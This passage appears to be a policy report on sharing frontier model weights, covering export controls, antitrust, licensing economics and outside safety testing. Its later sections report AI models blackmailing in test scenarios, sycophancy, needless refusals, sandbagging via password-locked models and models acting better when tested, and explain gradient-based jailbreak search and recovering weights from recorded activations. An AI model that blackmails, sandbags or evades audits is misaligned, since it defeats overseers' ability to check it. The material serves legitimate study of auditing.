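In each of these cases, and in OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor in 2026, the provider restricted access or threatened to, without having to prove anything in court. A lawsuit would be slower and less certain. The provider would have to show that the customer broke the terms and caused a measurable loss, and a judge might refuse to enforce a ban on competition or treat it as an attempt to create copyright by contract. A developer that had handed over its weights would have no access to cut off, so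 it would have to go to court.

### Export control and the 2025 rule on weights

US export controls can stop two companies from sharing weights even if both agree. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning certain kinds of technical information. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

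In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the bureau issued a rule that put some weights on its control list for the first time. It covered only closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have fallen just below this threshold. Developers would have needed a licence to send covered weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or certain close allies.

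The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department's reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### The letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government feared that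 this method would give users the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence, without first making a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for it. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm says that using these grounds for a worldwide ban on every foreign person is unprecedented.

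On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, but it did not address Fable 5. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

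### Whether an API reply exports anything

Someone abroad who uses Claude through an API does not receive its weights, so the government can restrict that use as an export only if it can argue that the user has received something else that is export-controlled.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that the Commerce Department will argue that offering access to the model amounts to releasing the technology, because a foreign developer could distil it. The essay objects that under the department's own 2016 guidance, potential access to technology is not a release. It also compares distillation to reverse engineering a computer program. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that computers run. With enough effort, someone can reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations do not treat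 that possibility as a release.

A model's answers are another possible basis for export control. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that this could cover some answers, such as those that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. This is a better argument for blocking those answers than for banning access to the whole model, because most of a model's answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. To justify a ban, the government would also have to show that the provider's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

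The department's past practice supports the view that access is not an export. According to Mayer Brown, the department's advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that the department does not already have that power. But a bill can also clarify an existing power, so it is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions.

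If a court accepted that API replies are exports, companies would have to check the nationality of anyone whose software sends prompts to a controlled model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such software could include coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents that call a model without the user knowing.

### Sharing weights with foreign staff

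Export law applies much more clearly to handing over weights than to answering prompts. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. An opponent could still argue that weights resemble object code because they are numbers that a computer runs and people cannot read. The argument would matter for foreign staff in the United States, because the deemed export rule excludes object code. The January 2025 rule avoided the problem by classifying weights as technology.

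With the 2025 rule and the 2026 letter gone, a company would not need a licence simply because a file contains a frontier model's weights. Sanctions and the restrictions on military uses and embargoed countries would still apply. If the government imposed a similar control, the two companies would need a licence or an exemption before any of the recipient's foreign employees could open the file, wherever they worked. The exemption of 26 June is a possible template because it covered named partners and their foreign staff.

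Until it had such permission, the recipient would have to list everyone with access to the weights, including researchers, contractors and system administrators, check their citizenship and residence, and exclude those who did not qualify. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would also restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A partner with a similar workforce would have the same difficulty. Sending the file to a data centre abroad would be an ordinary export, even if only Americans worked there.

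### When sharing between rivals restricts competition

Competition law does not forbid rivals from licensing technology to each other, and authorities often regard such licences as beneficial. But Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. Both can apply when competitors exchange sensitive information.

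A company that runs a rival's model weights can measure what each answer costs to produce and compare that with the published API price to estimate the rival's profit margin. Engineers who work together on the model may also learn about release dates and product plans. To reduce the risk that this information influences prices or competing products, the companies can limit it to staff who do not set prices or plan those products.

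A restriction in the licence can create more antitrust problems than sharing the weights does. The reported clause that barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030, for example, was a promise not to compete in a future market. A court would ask whether the partnership needed that promise or could have protected OpenAI's technology in a less restrictive way. American companies have had less official guidance on such questions since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

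### When a licence counts as a merger

A company that licenses a developer's models and hires its staff may also face merger control. Microsoft did both with Inflection, hiring nearly all of its team, but did not buy the company. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the deal qualified as a merger because the staff, their know-how and the licence together amounted to at least part of Inflection's business.

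The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal. Inflection's chatbot had few users in Britain, and the CMA did not consider Inflection a strong enough competitor for its loss to reduce competition substantially. The decision matters more for later deals, because it means that a company cannot avoid British merger control just by taking over a business without buying the legal entity that owns it.

By contrast, the CMA found in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger review, because Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gone on to acquire control. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models were far more valuable than its licence from Inflection, but OpenAI kept its staff and continued to run its own business.

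In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before certain large acquisitions. The authorities generally count an exclusive licence as an acquisition of assets, but not a non-exclusive one. This may be one reason why Microsoft, Google and Nvidia chose non-exclusive licences in their deals with smaller developers. The authorities can still challenge a deal with such a licence. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid a review. An authority reviewing Nvidia's deal with Poolside would first have to decide how much of the business had moved to Nvidia, since Poolside's founders stayed behind.

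## Why developers rarely sell weights, and why rivals rarely buy them

Two companies that want to share a model's weights can usually find a lawful way to do it. Few try, because the owner would usually lose more by handing over the weights than the other company would gain.

### The seller's calculation

Take a developer deciding whether to give another company a readable copy of its best model, with the right to run and modify it. The licence makes commercial sense for the developer only if

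fee > lost API profit + (chance of a leak × cost of a leak) + cost of a stronger competitor

The fee includes money and anything else of value that the buyer offers, such as computing power. Lost API profit covers the buyer's own purchases, which stop once it runs the model itself, and any customers it takes from the developer. The last term is the harm to the developer when the buyer uses what it learns or distils from the weights in its later models.

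In a hypothetical example, a rival buys API access that earns the developer $130 million in profit over the model's commercial life. If the rival had the weights, the developer would lose that profit, along with customers worth $390 million. There is also a 5% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $5.2 billion, which is an expected loss of $260 million. Competition from the rival's improved models would cost another $520 million. These losses total $1.3 billion, so the developer would need a fee above that. The rival expects to earn $910 million more with the weights than with the API and will not pay more than that, so no fee suits both companies.

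| Invented case, in $ millions | Lost API profit | Expected cost of a leak | Cost of a stronger competitor | Least the seller needs | Most the buyer offers | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival wants the newest model | 520 | 260 | 520 | 1,300 | 910 | No |
| Buyer does not compete | 130 | 260 | 0 | 390 | 910 | Yes |
| Rival also supplies scarce computing power | 520 | 260 | 520 | 1,300 | 1,410 | Yes |
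| Model is a year old | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 70 | No |
| Model is a year old and the rival has caught up | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 70 | Barely |

A buyer that does not compete with the developer takes no customers and builds no rival models, so the developer's main concern becomes the risk that the weights will leak. If the chance of a leak rose above 15%, the deal would fail again.

In the third case, the rival also provides computing power that the developer cannot get elsewhere and that would bring the developer $500 million in profit. Providing it might cost the rival little if its chips would otherwise sit idle.

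The effect of a model's age is less obvious. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to market prices. If every amount in the example fell 13-fold, the developer would still need more than the rival would pay.

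As a model ages, a deal becomes possible only if the developer's loss from selling the weights shrinks faster than the rival's gain from buying them. This could happen if the rival's own models had caught up and the rival had little left to learn from the old weights. But the two companies would then have only $10 million to share, and legal and engineering costs might use that up. The developer may prefer to keep an old model or give it away. In August 2025, for example, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year.

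### Why a contract does not remove the losses

The rival in the first case gains less than the developer loses, partly because both companies would be selling the same model. Each would cut its price to compete, so some of the developer's lost profit would go to customers instead of to the rival, which could not use it to pay the fee. Open-weight models already face this competition. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model in July 2026, while the cheapest other host charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

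Prices can fall this far because copying a model costs almost nothing. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, compares AI models with books and television shows, which are expensive to create but cheap to reproduce. A developer that sells its weights to a rival keeps its own copy, but the rival can then serve as many customers as its chips can handle.

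The developer could limit the price war by charging a royalty on every token the rival sells, but the rival would count the tokens. Moonshot faced this problem in August 2026, when it was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting its Kimi K3 model. The unresolved issues included data access and how to audit token use, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*.

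Token sales to customers leave invoices, but the developer would probably never know if a rival's researchers used the model on an internal cluster to generate training data. A flat annual fee avoids the need to count tokens but doesn't prevent private distillation. The developer would also know less about how people use its model. NTIA points out that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve theirs. A developer whose licensee served the customers would lack them too, unless the contract gave it the data.

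When the licence ends, the rival has to delete every copy, including backups and fine-tuned versions, and the developer has to trust that it has done so. The rival may still keep models it has distilled from the weights, unless the contract covers those too. Its engineers will also remember what they learned.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described another obstacle in 1962, now known as Arrow's information paradox. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. An API solves much of this problem for language models, because a rival can test the model's answers for months without seeing the weights. But the rival still cannot find out how well the model responds to its own fine-tuning methods, how fast the model runs on its chips, or how much the model's activations would help in training a student model.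 A trial copy would let the rival test all of this, but it would also expose the developer to most of the risks that the fee is supposed to cover.

The paradox applies more strongly to research methods than to weights, since explaining a method often gives it away. For weights, the companies can agree to share revenue, so the buyer pays according to what the model earns. That again raises the problem of auditing the buyer's sales.

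### What the buyer could do instead

A company should pay no more for weights than the value they add over its next-best option, which is often the API. The API is enough for comparing a rival's model with the company's own, writing code, or answering customers' questions, and the provider runs and updates the model.

The API's main weakness is that the provider can withdraw it. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, written after the US government and Anthropic restricted access to frontier models in June 2026, reports that businesses and governments were speeding up efforts to obtain AI that nobody else could switch off. A proprietary licence would only partly meet this need, because the owner could still revoke it.

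Running another developer's model also takes up chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026). Just holding the weights in memory would take twenty chips with 80 gigabytes each, and serving users would take more. Analysts cited by Reuters expect few customers to run K3 themselves. A frontier developer has enough chips, but it can't use the ones running a rival's model to run its own. It may also have to rewrite software for a different kind of chip.

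The model loses value while the companies negotiate and the engineers adapt it. At Epoch AI's average rate, the cost of matching its performance falls about 3.6-fold in six months. Roodman and Bye found that this cost falls even faster just after a performance level first appears, by 66% in a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competition drives the price down. In October 2026, for example, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the new Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026).

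A buyer can protect itself by insisting on rights to future models, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. But the seller then has to give up much more, and the buyer may become dependent on a competitor's research.

Another developer's weights can also bring legal and political trouble. Moonshot has been accused of distilling Fable to create K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the company could end up on a US trade blacklist. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited changes to the architecture. A cloud company that built a service on K3 would still have to plan for possibly losing the right to offer it.

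Finally, a company that wants weights can often get good ones for free. The strongest open-weight models were months behind the frontier in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's analysis in Hindustan Times. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged by a year or less in 2025. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model derives from Alibaba's Qwen. Coinbase's chief executive said the company nearly halved its AI spending by steering employees towards cheaper models such as Kimi and GLM, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*.

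Free weights are less useful to a developer already at the frontier, which wants abilities that open models still lack. But its own models are probably close in ability to its rival's, so buying the rival's weights would give it only the abilities its own models lack.

### How the known deals fit

OpenAI's licence to Microsoft resembles the invented case in which the buyer supplies scarce computing power. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI had not yet launched an API, so it had almost no API profit to lose. Microsoft's reported promise not to build its own AGI would have reduced what OpenAI stood to lose by strengthening a competitor. OpenAI has since found other suppliers of computing power and built a large business of its own. It has also made the licence non-exclusive and begun winding down transfers of research methods, as the calculation would predict.

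Anthropic pays a rival, SpaceX, cash for computing power without giving up any known rights to its weights. A company that supplies chips therefore gets a licence to a developer's weights only if the developer cannot pay cash for the chips.

Apple is closer to a non-competing buyer, because its models mainly serve its own products. Google may lose some users to a better Siri, but Apple is unlikely to take many of Google's API customers. This would make full access to Gemini commercially plausible, though it is not evidence that Apple has it.

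Inflection, Adept and Character.AI licensed their technology when their leaders left to join the buyers, so the companies had less future business to protect. Poolside is continuing its research, but it licensed its technology to Nvidia after failing to raise money for a large cluster.

These deals fit the calculation fairly well, but a handful of deals is easy to explain after the fact. A stricter test would compare them with the offers developers refused, which almost never become public.

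### Developers that give their weights away

A developer that publishes its weights receives no fee, so it must either gain something else or have little to lose. Nvidia gains because more models mean more demand for its chips. NTIA lists other possible benefits, including wider adoption, free improvements by outsiders and the chance to charge for licences later. In 2023 Microsoft supported Meta's free Llama 2, even though it might reduce the value of OpenAI's models. A Microsoft spokesperson explained that a choice of models would help make Azure the main cloud platform for AI.

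Chinese developers had less API profit at stake when they began publishing strong models, and free weights helped them win users abroad. But this popularity has not earned them much money. According to Finance.ua's *Все китайские ИИ-компании вместе зарабатывают в 10 раз меньше*, the research company Rhodium Group put annualised revenue at about $500 million for DeepSeek and $1 billion for Moonshot, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. Free weights are only part of the reason, since Chinese developers also charge lower prices and have less money to invest.

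Some developers that release model weights openly have begun to withhold some of them as their need for revenue has grown. In spring 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to a shortage of funding. Both companies continued to release other models openly.

Moonshot chose a middle course. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required large commercial users only to display the model's name. The K3 licence also requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs calls this approach "paid weights". In September, Amazon began offering K3 on Bedrock under a revenue-sharing arrangement,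 according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026). The companies' split is not public.

If the report is right, Amazon is paying for weights that anyone can download, even though it develops competing models. The decision is easier for Moonshot than for a closed developer because Moonshot had already accepted the risks of misuse and stronger competitors when it published the weights. A hosting fee only has to exceed the API profit that Moonshot loses to Amazon. At K3's original price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $4.50 without having to run the model itself.

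Moonshot's bargaining position depends on hosts respecting the licence. If copyright does not protect weights, a host that never accepted the licence might refuse to pay. A large cloud company has more to lose from such a dispute than a small one, and it may also want Moonshot's help with the next model.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amid those reports, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others signed an open letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

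The signers argue that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. They expect open weights to increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a closed developer might miss. They also think relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

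Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries about more powerful models, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights and finds it very hard to monitor their use or keep safeguards in place. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

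Both sides therefore accept that publication is irreversible, but they disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The July intrusion at Hugging Face supports the signers' view in one case, since closed models refused to analyse the attack and an open model analysed it. Amodei's main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Experience with computer intrusions is a poor guide to that risk. Amodei wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

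Each company's position also suits its business to some extent. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing, so both benefit when customers have more models to run. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives could reduce its profit margins. Before OpenAI signed the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, said the resulting scrutiny could lead to rules that protect the largest developers from competition.

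Commercial interest does not fully explain Anthropic's position. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though it would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors. ChinaTalk also notes that Anthropic estimated it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese users, although the cutoff also made it harder for Chinese developers to distil Claude.

OpenAI's and Google's releases are better evidence of their incentives than their signatures on the letter, which does not commit anyone to publish a model. Among the 18 open-weight models that Amazon added to Bedrock in December 2025, the largest from OpenAI had 120 billion parameters and the largest from Google had 27 billion (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models*, 2025). Both companies kept the weights of their flagship models private.

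## Access to a rival's model for safety testing

Developers sometimes let a rival test their models for dangerous behaviour. In the best-known case, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. Both companies ran the tests through APIs, so neither needed the other's weights.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already available to the public. The companies showed each other their results before publishing them on 27 August, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

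Each company relaxed some of its API's safety filters because they would have blocked many test prompts. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* describes versions of the models with fewer built-in safeguards, but both companies' reports refer to safeguards outside the model. The testers therefore still encountered the refusals each model learned in training.

Access was not quite equal. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, but the report by OpenAI (2025) quotes passages of Opus 4's reasoning. Anthropic's test software also handled tools in a way unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations.

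For its largest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude play users and invent situations in more than a thousand long conversations, and another copy of Claude scored them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI mainly tested whether the Claude models followed the right instructions, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, invented facts or deceived people.

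| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone | o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version of the test |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
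| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70%; OpenAI's models answered more but made more errors |
| OpenAI | Thirteen scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

Neither company meant these results as a ranking. OpenAI had developed almost all of its deception scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In another test, OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised forms. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader.

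The exchange also did not depend on good commercial relations. Both companies published their findings even though Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

### Talks about another round

Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers involved, hoped such tests would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica. But in Anthropic's own report, Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run would be easier to scale.

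In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to agreeing on another exchange. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, each would have received API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to retain the other's data. That promise would help prevent either company from using the tests as a cover for distillation. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* reported that the agreement would have been legally binding, but that it was unclear whether the companies had concluded it and neither would comment. Neither appears to have published results from a second round.

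The same month, Elon Musk proposed a broader scheme in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would let competitors run safety tests on their models before release. Musk said the other developers had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Unlike the reported OpenAI–Anthropic deal, the scheme would have covered unreleased models, but it would not necessarily have involved access to weights.

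Researchers can compare rival developers' models without a special agreement when they need only the models' answers, which ordinary customers can buy. For example, participants in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic worked with the developer Thinking Machines Lab to generate more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between competing principles. They found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently.

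### What auditors could do with a model's internals

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a thorough safety review requires more than a model's answers, and that auditors should also be able to use its gradients and activations and to fine-tune it. An auditor who sees only answers can show that a model sometimes misbehaves, but has much weaker grounds for concluding that it will not. The auditor also cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

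Gradients help auditors search for prompts that defeat safeguards. Suppose an auditor is looking for 20 tokens that will make a model comply when added to a forbidden request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change one of the 20. Through an API, the auditor has to try the changes one at a time. With gradients, one backward pass through the model gives a rough estimate of the effect of each change, and the auditor can test the few hundred most promising.

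An auditor without access to a closed model's gradients can run the same search on an open-weight model and try the resulting prompts on the closed one. When Andy Zou and colleagues did this in 2023, their prompts often worked on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. This is only weak evidence that Claude 2 was safer, because a search using Claude 2's own gradients might have found prompts that worked.

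An auditor who can alter a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, doesn't have to search for a prompt that makes it comply with a dangerous request. If a small change to the activations makes the model comply, an undiscovered prompt might do the same. The auditor can also use interpretability tools to look for internal patterns associated with deception, which may be present even when the model's answers look innocent.

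Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model does not show in ordinary tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. Auditors could use this method to check whether a model was deliberately underperforming, if the provider let them choose the data and training method.

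An experiment at Anthropic gives the most direct comparison of the two kinds of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one team with only API access failed. This supports Casper's argument, but only weakly, because only one team worked without the weights. The successful teams also used the training data, which a developer could show to an auditor without releasing the weights.

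### Objections to giving auditors the weights

The main objection is security. Each organisation that receives a copy of the weights is another place they can leak from, and a small non-profit would struggle to match a frontier developer's defences. In 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the company's Miqu model.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic feared outside evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One person told Reuters that the companies were considering having their own employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. These concerns would be greater if the evaluator worked for a competing developer.

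Another objection is that auditors can learn a great deal from answers, documents and interviews, without a copy of the weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face together with Redwood Research. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says METR proposes to conduct such investigations by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

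Documents can also change an auditor's conclusions. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor with only the weights could not have discovered this, because the weights contain no record of how a company monitors its models.

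Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and internal test results, so the disagreement is mainly about whether auditors need access to a model's internals as well. The case for that access is strongest when a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, because auditors then can't rely on its answers or the company's records of past answers alone.

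### Proposals for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes regular audits of whole companies as well as single models. Auditors would receive "deep, secure access" to non-public information, which could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. Their level of access would depend on how confident they needed to be in their conclusions.

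The paper defines four assurance levels. Level 1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible.

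To protect its secrets, a company could show the most sensitive information to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and working for AI companies, which would reduce the risk of an auditor taking a developer's secrets to a rival.

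### Testing internals without releasing a copy

The simplest way to let outsiders study a model's internals is to have them work on the developer's machines, where the weights stay. The tester signs a confidentiality agreement and can then use software on those machines to record activations, compute gradients or fine-tune a temporary copy. The developer checks what the tester takes away and deletes the temporary copy afterwards. This allows nearly any test that full weight access would, but the developer can watch the tester's work and may be able to influence it.

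A tester could do much of the same work remotely. The tester sends a small program that specifies what to measure, such as the activations in one layer while the model processes certain texts. The developer's server checks the program, runs it alongside the model and returns the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University, already lets outside researchers study large open-weight models this way. No frontier developer is publicly known to offer such a service for its proprietary models.

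A developer that did so would have to limit what the tool returns, because detailed activations can give away the weights. Each matrix W in a model turns a list of input numbers, x, into a list of outputs, y:

y = W × x

If a tester records a weight matrix's input x and output y for enough different tokens, they can use ordinary algebra to calculate the matrix W, apart from small rounding errors. They need at least as many tokens as the matrix has inputs, so a matrix with 10,000 inputs would require at least 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. A tester who could record the inputs and outputs of every matrix could copy nearly the whole model. Having the tool return a summary instead, such as one score per text, would be safer.

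A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that uses confidential computing, could hide each side's material from the other:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test program and on which results may leave the machine.
2. Both use remote attestation to check that the machine is running that program and nothing else.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with the test questions.
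4. The machine runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

Enclaves would also stop the developer from training its model on the tester's questions or seeing weapons questions that a government wants to keep secret. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted this approach with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The pilot tested the procedure on a small public model in place of Claude, a frontier model. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the field's security priorities.

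### Neutral testers

A developer can also have an organisation that builds no competing models do the testing. The developer then does not have to show a rival how its unreleased models work, which also avoids some competition law concerns. Neutral testers have received more access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, but could also see the model's raw reasoning and use a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, and its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

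Testers often have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 took two weeks, and that the UK institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with the weights, a tester could do only limited interpretability work in a week.

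Voluntary access can also end. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. On 1 December, the institute nonetheless published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested with their safeguards off.

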